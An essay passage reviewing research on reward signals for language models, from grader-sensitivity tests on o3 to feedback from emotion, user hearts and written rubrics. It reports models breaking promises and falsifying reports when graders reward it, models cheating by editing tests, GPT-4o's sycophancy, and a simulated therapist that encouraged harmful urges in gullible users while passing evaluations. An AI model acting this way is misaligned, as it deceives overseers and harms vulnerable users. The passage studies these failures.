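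Højmark and colleagues didn't rely on such notes for their main measurements, because a model may suspect that a claim in its prompt is a test. Instead they made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users preferred longer loops. The other copy's documents said the opposite. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used comprehensions:

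grader gap = rate when the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops − rate when the grader likes loops and users like comprehensions

The gap is 0 for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows users. The documents have to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users want the same.

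The group's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers four stages of a training run in which o3 had reinforcement learning but no safety training. For each stage, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of the model, using three coding-style choices and pairing the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as the run progressed. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to everyone.

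They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
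| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time in the right-hand column, so it looks honest there. But it nearly always broke the promise when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, also showed a large gap for the late version and a small one for the early version.

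To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one of them, the average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. For a second, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method did less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users. On three of four tests, this model appeared to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because that training had been too weak.

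The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, not a reward model trained on human comparisons. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, but not that a model trained on comparisons writes letters to score well with its reward model. Højmark and colleagues suggest, however, that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation.

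Researchers could run a similar test on condolence letters. They would train one copy of the writing model on documents in which the reward model scores sentimental letters highly and bereaved people prefer restraint, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. If each copy wrote the kind of letter that its documents described the reward model as favouring, collecting more comparisons might not help. A writing model that accurately predicts the reward model's scores gets the same high scores as one that has learned to avoid mawkishness, so training does not favour the second.

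## Praise, blame and emotion as training feedback

A rater who picks the better of two letters doesn't record why. A comment such as "lovely opening, but the ending grates" is more informative because it identifies which part worked and which didn't, and it also conveys some feeling. But reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so a developer who wants to train on such comments has to convert them to numbers.

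### From a comment to a reward

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, developed an early method. The learner, an AI system, splits a comment into pieces at the punctuation. For each piece it estimates the sentiment, as a positive or negative number, and works out which features of its behaviour the piece is about. It then infers how much the teacher values each feature by finding weights that explain the sentiments:

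sentiment ≈ f₁ · w₁ + f₂ · w₂ + …

Here w is the weight of a feature and f is the share of the comment that concerns it. The learner starts by assuming each weight probably lies between −10 and 10, and revises its estimates after every comment.

A description such as "the ending grates" applies to the feature it names. General praise such as "good job" applies to everything the learner has just done, so the method divides it equally among the features of that behavior. An instruction such as "you should have ended with the garage story" applies to the features of the recommended action.

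Suppose "lovely opening" scores +17 and "but the ending grates" scores −10. The user then reads a second draft with the same opening and a new ending, and says "lovely letter", which also scores +17. With the settings Sumers and colleagues used, the estimates would change as follows.

| Comment | Opening | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Lovely opening, but the ending grates" | 16.7 | −9.8 | 0 |
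| "Lovely letter" | 17.0 | −9.8 | 15.8 |

The second comment doesn't mention the new ending. But the opening is only half of the letter, so it accounts for only about 8 of the 17 points, and the learner attributes most of the rest to the new ending. If the user had politely said "lovely letter" about the first draft, the opening and the grating ending would each have received 16.3.

The method preserves more than a single score for the letter would, but it still reduces feeling to whether it is positive or negative and how strong it is. The learner can't identify what was wrong with the ending unless an engineer has defined a suitable feature. If the only relevant feature is "ends with a psalm", the learner will avoid ending letters with psalms, even if the user disliked only that one.

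Sumers and colleagues tested the method in a game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, while a teacher, who knew what each shape was worth, sent messages between rounds. After 104 pairs of people had played, 148 new teachers each taught one of three artificial learners. The scores are percentages of the best possible result.

| Learner | Mean score |
|---|---|
| "Literal": the method above | 34.7 |
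| Neural network that predicts the shapes' values directly from messages and behaviour | 35.0 |
| "Pragmatic": the literal method with two extra assumptions | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner treats a remark with no obvious sentiment as positive, so "pink circles" means that pink circles are good. It treats anything the teacher doesn't mention as probably not worth pursuing. These assumptions brought it close to the performance of human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores.

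Both assumptions work better for a game with nine kinds of object than for a letter. If the sentiment program didn't know the word "grates", the pragmatic learner would treat "but the ending grates" as mild praise. If the user praised only the opening, the learner would lower its rating of the middle, which the user may have liked too. The neural network had trouble with negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data, and "the ending grates" is a negative description.

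Language models can now do much of the interpreting. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one to work out which features a remark concerns and how the user wants them to change, then combines this with the user's physical corrections of a robot or a simulated car. This cut the error in the inferred reward by over 70% compared with physical corrections alone. A language model would presumably understand "grates", but the remark would still become a set of weights.

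### When to instruct and when to describe

Teachers in the shapes game seldom gave instructions. They praised or criticised the learner's behaviour in 63% of rounds, described what was valuable in 34% and said what it should have done in only 6%. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, argue that the choice between instructing and describing should depend on how long the learner will have to act without further help. They call this the horizon, H, and define the value of a remark as:

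value = (1/H) · reward now + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in future situations

Suppose a user tells a model writing a letter to "start with the garage story". This instruction is worth 10 for the current letter but an average of only 2 for later ones. The description "I prefer particular memories to general praise" is worth 7 for the current letter and 6 for later ones. The instruction is better if the model will write only one letter, by 10 to 7, but the description is better if it will write four, by an average of 6.25 per letter to 4.

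People seem to follow this pattern. In one experiment, 99 participants played guides advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Nearly all used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch and descriptions for those who would go on to others. A simulated tourist that took the remarks literally earned an average of 0.79 per choice in future patches. One that also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking, and what the guide must value to have chosen that remark, earned 0.94.

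A guide who cared only about the tourist's earnings would sometimes exaggerate, such as by saying spotted mushrooms were worth 2 when they were worth 1. The participants usually chose the true description instead, which makes descriptions more informative. But they were choosing from a menu, and people who comment on a friend's draft may be less careful. A learner that took "I absolutely love it" literally would often overestimate the draft's quality.

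### Faces, brains and voices

People also react to machines without meaning to teach them anything. They scowl at robot vacuum cleaners, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues observe in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020). These reactions take no extra effort, whereas people soon tire of giving feedback by pressing buttons.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment by Joost Broekens that used nine stickers on a person's face to help a computer recognise expressions. Each expression added a fixed amount to a robot's usual reward, and the robot learned faster. Li and colleagues then ran a much larger study with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, who trained a video-game character by pressing keys while a camera recorded their faces. A neural network later learned to predict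 the key presses from the faces. Its predictions were more accurate for visitors who believed that their expressions would count, because these visitors exaggerated their expressions, making them deliberate signals like the key presses.

Cui and colleagues tried to capture more spontaneous reactions. The researchers told participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and paid them according to the earnings of a simulated taxi. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank the events by value, but only one did significantly better than chance. A neural network trained on the recordings also beat chance. When ten new people watched the taxi, the network improved on random driving in nine of the ten sessions.

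The payments gave everybody the same reason to smile or frown. Cui and colleagues point out that without them, a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Tears over a condolence letter are at least as ambiguous, since the reader may be grateful or hurt.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that decodes brain signals into rewards for a simulated robot arm, which had to move objects around obstacles. The arm learned about as well from these rewards as from a detailed programmed reward. Using brain signals avoids the problem of exaggerated smiles.

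A person's reaction also depends on what they think the learner is doing. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed comments by people who had watched a simulated cleaning robot learn. Some thought its exploration was aimless, and one wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". Hilpert and colleagues propose that the robot should signal when its predictions are changing a lot, which might reduce undeserved criticism. They have tested the signal only in simulation, without human teachers.

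Cui and colleagues also count tone of voice as feedback, although they tested only faces and head movements. Transcripts of speech lose most of that tone. If a user reads the last line of a letter and says "oh, lovely" sarcastically, the transcript contains only praise. The method from the shapes game might score it +17 and raise the value of the ending to 16.7, when the user meant something closer to the opposite. Similarly, a doubtful "It's … nice" becomes "It's nice". A system that works from the recording can keep the pitch and the pauses, but it still has to interpret them, because a recently bereaved person might say "it's lovely" in a flat voice and mean it.

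### Satisfaction in ordinary conversations

Chatbot users produce a lot of written feedback in normal use. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies to chatbot answers in 10,000 exchanges from a public collection of conversations. About 82% of the replies expressed no clear opinion of the answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

Peng and colleagues then built a larger dataset of 186,000 answers, graded by the user's reaction. Rejecting the answer counts as 1, correcting an error as 2, engaging with the answer as 3 and expressing satisfaction as 4. Their reward model estimates the probabilities that the grade will be above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds them to 1. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the reward is 2.8. Training the model doesn't require pairs of answers, so it doesn't use the Bradley–Terry formula.

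It scored 69.7% on a test of whether reward models can ignore superficial style, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model in the study. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. Feedback from more users also produced a better reward model from the same amount of data.

However, users often get angry when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, and in those cases their anger is poor evidence about the quality of the answer. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only 572 such cases, but leaving out the corrections reduced how often the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal, from 90.4% of the time to 28.5%.

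### When approval becomes the target

Meta has trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to a message with a heart, which users do for about one message in a thousand. They trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

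| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" became more common because people often send a heart as they end a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply to nearly every message. Han and colleagues also found that the chatbot's tone became "more positive and bubbly", and that both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the original chatbot replies to a user who is having a bad day and ends by asking what is on the user's mind, as a friend probably would. The reply with the higher heart score ends with reassurance that tough times are temporary and a list of resources, which a user may well appreciate.

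OpenAI had a more public failure with user ratings in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

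The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and other parts of the update, such as changes to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. The Meta experiment is better evidence that rewarding approval can change a model's manner, because it varied only the weight on approval.

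Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but they couldn't yet say precisely why. They hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the measured approval of users who had tried the model in advance, and released it.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its documentation as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum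 to GPT-5 System Card*.

An earlier study suggests that such tests can miss the worst cases. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging these urges. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

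The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also used another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were probably easier to exploit than real ones, and OpenAI's newer tests may be better. Still, a test that averages over all users could easily fail to detect harm to one in fifty.

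### Whether averaging approval flattens emotion

*Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on emotion in AI, claims that training on average human preferences produces "homogenised affect", giving every model the same helpful-assistant persona and suppressing emotional diversity. It cites two papers in support but gives no measurements.

The Meta experiment offers some support for a narrower range, since the chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. But a chatbot can become more cheerful without its range narrowing. Suppose that, on a scale from −5 to 5, its replies to bad news have a tone of −2 and its replies to good news a tone of 3. If training raises these to −1 and 4, the chatbot is more cheerful but its range is the same. If training raises only the replies to bad news, to 1, the range shrinks from 5 points to 2. Han and colleagues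 report the change in average tone but not in range. Their example of the user having a bad day hints at a narrower range, but it is only one example.

Averaging also doesn't have to make a model sound the same in every situation. A reward model scores a reply in the context of the conversation, so it can favour a grave reply after a death and a delighted one after a birth, and most raters would presumably agree on both. Averaging is more likely to remove differences between people in the same situation, such as whether a mourner would welcome a joke about her father. Even those differences can survive if the conversation reveals what the person is like. The manipulative chatbot therapist, for example, treated gullible and independent users very differently, though that isn't the kind of diversity the survey has in mind.

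The choice of hearts as the signal may explain the cheerfulness of Meta's chatbot better than averaging does. People tend to send hearts in affectionate exchanges and when saying goodbye, and they may not think to send one for a restrained, serious reply, even if it was what they needed. A chatbot trained to earn hearts from a single user might become just as bubbly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one chatbot on hearts and another on the same users' answers to "Did this reply suit the moment?", then compare the range of tone in their replies to good and bad news.

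## Written scoring criteria, and how much human judgement they leave out

Developers who train a chatbot on hearts have to guess what users liked about its replies. Developers who use a rubric set out the standard in advance. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, divide the judge model's weighted total by the sum of the weights, so that the reward lies between 0 and 1:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

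Here s is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose an engineer writes a four-line rubric for the condolence letter, and a model produces two drafts. The tearful draft reads: "Dear Jo, When I remember your father patiently teaching us to reverse into that tiny garage, my heart shatters into a thousand weeping pieces. On Thursday I shall bring you a lasagne salted with my tears." The quiet draft reads: "Dear Jo, I'm so sorry about your dad. I still hear him every time I reverse into a garage. Please don't feel you have to write back."

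| Criterion | Weight | Tearful draft | Quiet draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions something the father did | 3 | Yes | Unclear |
| Offers a specific kind of help | 2 | Yes | No |
| Avoids stock phrases about heaven | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the friend's first name | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The tearful draft gets 8 points out of 8, for a reward of 1. The quiet draft gets a reward of 0.75 if the judge gives credit for the hint about the father's driving lessons, and 0.38 if it requires a plain statement.

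The engineer could add a fifth line, "is not mawkish", with a weight of 4. The tearful draft then gets 0.67, while the quiet one gets 0.83 from the lenient judge and 0.58 from the strict one, so the strict judge still wrongly ranks the tearful draft higher. The new line also depends on how well the judge model recognises mawkishness.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge that we can't fully put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes two sources of it. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from having and using a body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community, whose norms change too often for anyone to write them all down.

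Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch use the genuine love letter as an example of something no fixed rule can cover, because people keep changing what counts as genuine. The same may well be true of condolence letters. "Thoughts and prayers" was presumably sincere once, but a rubric that gave a point for it today would reward a cliché.

### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement can be captured in written criteria. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements across mathematics, coding, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, creative writing and humour. They turned it into 42 tasks of predicting which texts people preferred.

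The researchers collected decisions that people had already made for their own reasons, rather than asking anyone for ratings. The decisions came from gatekeepers, such as reviewers who accept or reject a paper, from experts who pick a few winners from a large pool, and from crowds who vote. Only about 16 million of the judgements were recorded individually, and the rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

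For each task, the researchers compared three ways of predicting the outcome:

- Programs check whatever a computer can check without a judge, such as whether new code passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
- Written criteria, which a language model scores, are added to the programs. One criterion for stories is "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds", and one for mathematical answers is "brief, inevitable, clear argument".
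- The full model is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that the researchers trained directly on the texts and people's choices. Like a reward model, it learns from examples.

Each method's score, between 0.5 and 1, is the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The articulability gap is the full model's score minus the score of the criteria and programs together. The verifiability gap is the amount by which the criteria improve on the programs alone.

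One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote on it. Programs scored 0.609, programs with criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share is how much of the full model's advantage over guessing the criteria and programs reproduce:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

By the same calculation, programs alone reproduce 37%.

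### Which judgements the criteria missed

Spangher and colleagues analysed the texts of nineteen tasks in more detail. Across those tasks, the average share of human judgement that criteria and programs failed to reproduce varied widely by field.

| Field | Average share missed | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 39% | 36–42% |
| Creative writing | 39% | 34–44% |
| Humour | 15% | 13–19% |
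| Coding | 14% | 8–28% |
| Comments on proposed regulations | 14% | 12–15% |
| Mathematics | 12% | 5–26% |
| Press releases | 11% | One task |

Checking correctness misses some human judgement even in mathematics and coding, which developers often treat as fields where a program can check the answer. Correctness alone doesn't determine which answer people accept when they ask a mathematical question online, and programs that checked it scored at most 0.55 at predicting their choice.

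Criteria missed an average of 30% for whole compositions, such as papers and stories, and 13% for answers to a stated problem. Technical vocabulary doesn't explain the size of the gap, since mathematics has the most jargon and nearly the smallest gap. A condolence letter is a composition, so these results suggest that a rubric would miss much of what people want from one. But the researchers noticed the difference between compositions and answers only after seeing the results, and none of their tasks involves letters.

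Criteria and programs together reproduced about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes on Reddit jokes, although Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the strongest criteria were how shareable a joke is and how well it misleads the reader before a reveal. Programs alone typically reproduced only 30% across the humour tasks, so what makes a joke popular seems fairly easy to describe in words but hard to compute with a program.

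This result is weaker than it may seem, because "shareable" comes close to meaning that people will like the joke, and a judge model can apply that criterion only because it was trained on many jokes and people's reactions to them. The humorous texts in the study were also very short, usually under 31 words. Among the tasks based on crowd votes, those with longer texts tended to have larger gaps.

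Written criteria came closest to matching the full model when predicting expert picks, and fell furthest short when predicting crowd votes. For computer science papers, they captured 64% of the full model's ability to predict which papers a conference would single out. The figure was 61% for which papers it would accept and 58% for which would be highly cited. The criteria did at least as well as the full model at predicting an annual list of the fifty best very short stories. Spangher and colleagues suggest that criteria work better for expert picks because experts have to defend their selections, which favours reasons they can state.

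A small gap can also mean that the full model learned very little. No method scored much above 0.6 on the list of fifty stories, so neither the criteria nor the full model captured most of the editors' taste. The gap also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. But the decisions involving more people were mostly made by crowds rather than experts, and crowds also respond to things outside the text, such as the time of posting.

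### Missing criteria and spurious cues

The criteria might have done badly because the researchers hadn't found the right ones, though they drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and had language models propose more based on examples. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the score was levelling off at 0.668.

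To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to species already on the list, few species probably remain. The estimate is:

possible further gain = G · μ / (1 − μ)

G is how much the search has improved the score so far, and μ is the share of the latest proposals that were new. For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives a possible further gain of about 0.009.

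That estimate looks too low. When the researchers added criteria from three other published search methods, the score rose by 0.038 to 0.703. The formula estimates only what more of the same search would find, and a different search can find other kinds of criteria. According to the paper's main text, the estimate held at all 30 points where the researchers could check it, but according to an appendix it held at only 18, with most of the failures early in a search. Across thirteen tasks, the wider set of criteria, with an allowance for undiscovered ones, cut the average share missed from 38% to 21%.

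The full model could also have an unfair advantage if it uses spurious cues, which predict people's choices without being part of what they value. For example, an answer may get more votes because it appears first on the page. Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues in several ways, including scoring texts after scrambling the words, since a measure that still works on a scrambled joke isn't measuring wit. They also tested the procedure by adding a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the procedure detected this planted cue.

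They listed 70 spurious cues for story upvotes, including short, choppy paragraphs and the number of dialogue marks. Removing the influence of these cues lowered the full model's score from 0.792 to 0.737. The share of human judgement that written criteria capture therefore depends heavily on which figures one uses.

| Criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Original set (0.665) | Uncorrected (0.792) | 57% |
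| Original set (0.665) | Corrected for spurious cues (0.737) | 70% |
| Wider set, with allowance (0.712) | Uncorrected (0.792) | 73% |
| Wider set, with allowance (0.712) | Corrected for spurious cues (0.737) | 89% |

The two corrected rows favour the criteria, because they lower the full model's score without removing the same cues from the criteria's score. Correcting for length can also remove real quality, since longer stories may get more votes partly because they are better. Even so, 57% is probably too low, and it would be a mistake to conclude that over 40% of readers' taste in stories cannot be put into words.

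Someone also has to decide which cues are spurious. A reader who finds choppy paragraphs gripping would say they help make a story good. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that no statistic can settle this, and they left the final decision on each cue to a language model. Measuring how much judgement the criteria leave out therefore also requires a judgement about good writing.

The correction matters even more for other tasks. Of the thirteen corrected tasks, the full model still scored higher than the criteria on only three: story upvotes, citations and one task about public comments on regulations. For joke upvotes, its score fell to 0.641, well below the criteria's 0.721. Spangher and colleagues call the other ten results uninformative because the correction is deliberately severe. That is fair, but the evidence for a gap in those ten tasks is still weaker than the uncorrected scores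 suggest.

Timing is another problem for the stories. The time and order of posting alone predicted upvotes with a score of 0.829, better than the full model's score from the text. When the researchers treated timing as another spurious cue, the full model's remaining advantage over the criteria fell from 0.097 to 0.037. Among stories at a similar place in the posting order, the advantage was between 0.057 and 0.089.

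### What the gap measures

Spangher and colleagues found that a trained model predicts people's choices better than the written criteria do, and they tried to rule out other explanations, including weak judge models and differences between subfields. They don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, and none of their tests separates somatic from collective tacit knowledge. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might have thought of criteria that the automatic search missed.

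The criteria also depend on their reader. "No stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds" means something to a language model trained on millions of stories, but would be useless to a program trained on none. Human readers bring their own understanding to written rules too. In earlier research by Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

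Written criteria can also miss information that a judge model could use. When the researchers asked the judge directly whether a paper would be highly cited, without any criteria, it scored 0.835, compared with 0.724 for the criteria and programs. It may have memorized some of the papers. For stories, the direct question scored 0.607, which was worse than the criteria, so a judge's overall impression isn't always better than a list.

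Many of the criteria use evaluative words, such as "clear" and "inevitable", so their success doesn't show that anyone can restate people's judgements in neutral terms. Even an articulated share of 100% wouldn't count against the thesis of shapelessness. The gap shows only how much a particular set of criteria misses when a particular model applies them.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing neutral description. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without knowing how many votes it had received. A model trained on these descriptions scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same number of full stories, so the descriptions preserved 77% of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference.

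This suggests that much of what the criteria missed could be put into words. Plain words could describe what happened in a story well enough for a trained model to predict the votes it received, but nobody had managed to write down the rule connecting such descriptions to readers' preferences. People who learn to recognise tact from cases may also be able to describe each case without being able to state the rule. The remaining 23% needed the story itself, perhaps because a summary loses its rhythm and voice.

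### Choosing between answers

A difference in scores matters most when the scores are used to choose between texts. Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts, such as several stories written for the same prompt, in which people had chosen at least one text and not chosen at least one other. They checked how often the text that the full model scored highest was one that people had chosen, and did the same for the criteria.

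| Task | Full model's lead in correct picks | When the picks differed, full model right : criteria right |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited papers | 17.1 points | 4.4 : 1 |
| Accepted papers | 10.9 points | 2.1 : 1 |
| Accepted mathematical answers | 6.7 points | 1.4 : 1 |
| Upvoted stories | 6.1 points | 1.5 : 1 |

The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. The size of the articulability gap doesn't reliably predict how much better it did, because a small error can change which candidate is chosen when the candidates are close. Two good condolence letters would probably be this close.

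The researchers also compared the two methods on stories and answers that three language models wrote under six instructions, such as to write casually or in a literary style, along with the human originals. On average, the text the full model scored highest ranked at about the 70th percentile under the criteria, while the text the criteria scored highest ranked at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. Selecting by the criteria thus seems to lose more of what the full model has learned than selecting by the full model loses of what the criteria measure.

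For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue and a strong payoff, while the full model favoured a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. The quiet story did well on the two criteria about voice, but escalation and payoff carried more weight. At least in this case, part of the problem was weighing the qualities rather than naming them.

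Nobody asked human readers which of these stories they preferred, so the ones the full model selected might not be better. Spangher and colleagues also left reinforcement learning to future work, so their comparison shows only which finished text each method would select. A model trained on a rubric can learn to write texts that exploit it.

### What training on a rubric does

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied such exploitation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A judge model supplied the reward during training, and three leading models from different companies later checked its decisions.

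With a weak judge, the reward rose sharply but the answers improved much less. Early in the medical run, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. By the end they rejected 65%. Typical errors were giving full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements, and treating something the answer merely implied as if it had stated it. The right strictness depends on the task. Accepting implied content can hide a dangerous omission in a medical answer, but in the quiet draft of the condolence letter, leaving the father's driving lessons implicit may be tactful.

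In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges look for the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had a language model delete everything that met the criterion but keep the general remarks. One judge still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and a newer judge to 69.8%. In one example, an answer was supposed to ask where a patient lived but only mentioned that guidelines differ by region, and the judge still gave it credit. A similar judge might accept "I'm here if you need anything" as a specific offer of help.

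Mahmoud and colleagues removed most of these errors by using a better judge, but a deeper problem remained. After a medical run with a strong judge, they had the three leading models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

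Ratings on a seven-point scale help explain the reversal. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

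This is what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would lead one to expect when a reward omits something people care about. An engineer can list the things a condolence letter should include, but it can go wrong in too many ways to list, and anyone writing the criteria is unlikely to think of an image like the lasagne salted with tears.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't vary the balance of the rubrics, so they haven't shown that this balance caused the decline. The judges that preferred the original answers were language models, and the researchers had compared them with medical and scientific experts only on individual criteria, not on which answer was better overall. Still, the same three models reversed their verdict when they judged without the rubric, so a general difference between models and people can't easily explain the result.

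### Proposed remedies

Fan and Yoon's method is meant to stop judges from giving credit for missing content. Their judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it. Only the lowest score counts. They also revise unclear criteria during training, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Together with other changes, this raised results on a difficult medical benchmark by about 2.5 to 3.2 points. But the revisions have to preserve the meaning of the original rubric, so they can't add a quality that its author forgot.

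Yang and colleagues randomly leave out some of the criteria at each training step, usually 30–50% of them. They still score all the answers to a question on the same criteria, so the rewards remain comparable. They hope that a trick for satisfying one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, will earn reward less reliably. A variant leaves out similar criteria together, so that the trick can't keep earning reward through a near-duplicate of the omitted criterion.

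The method's largest improvement was on scientific questions, where the average score from a stronger judge late in training rose from 50.4 to 57.4. On medical questions, the gain was at most 3 points. But both versions of the science model had scored much higher earlier in training, peaking at 67.5 without the method and 69.8 with it. The method reduced the later decline from 21.5 points to 16.4. A developer who periodically checked the answers with a stronger judge and stopped near the peak would gain more than one who used the method and kept training.

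Leaving out some criteria also can't help if the rubric lacks the one that matters. The tearful draft meets all four criteria in the letter rubric, so it gets the full reward whichever ones remain, and the quiet draft never scores higher.

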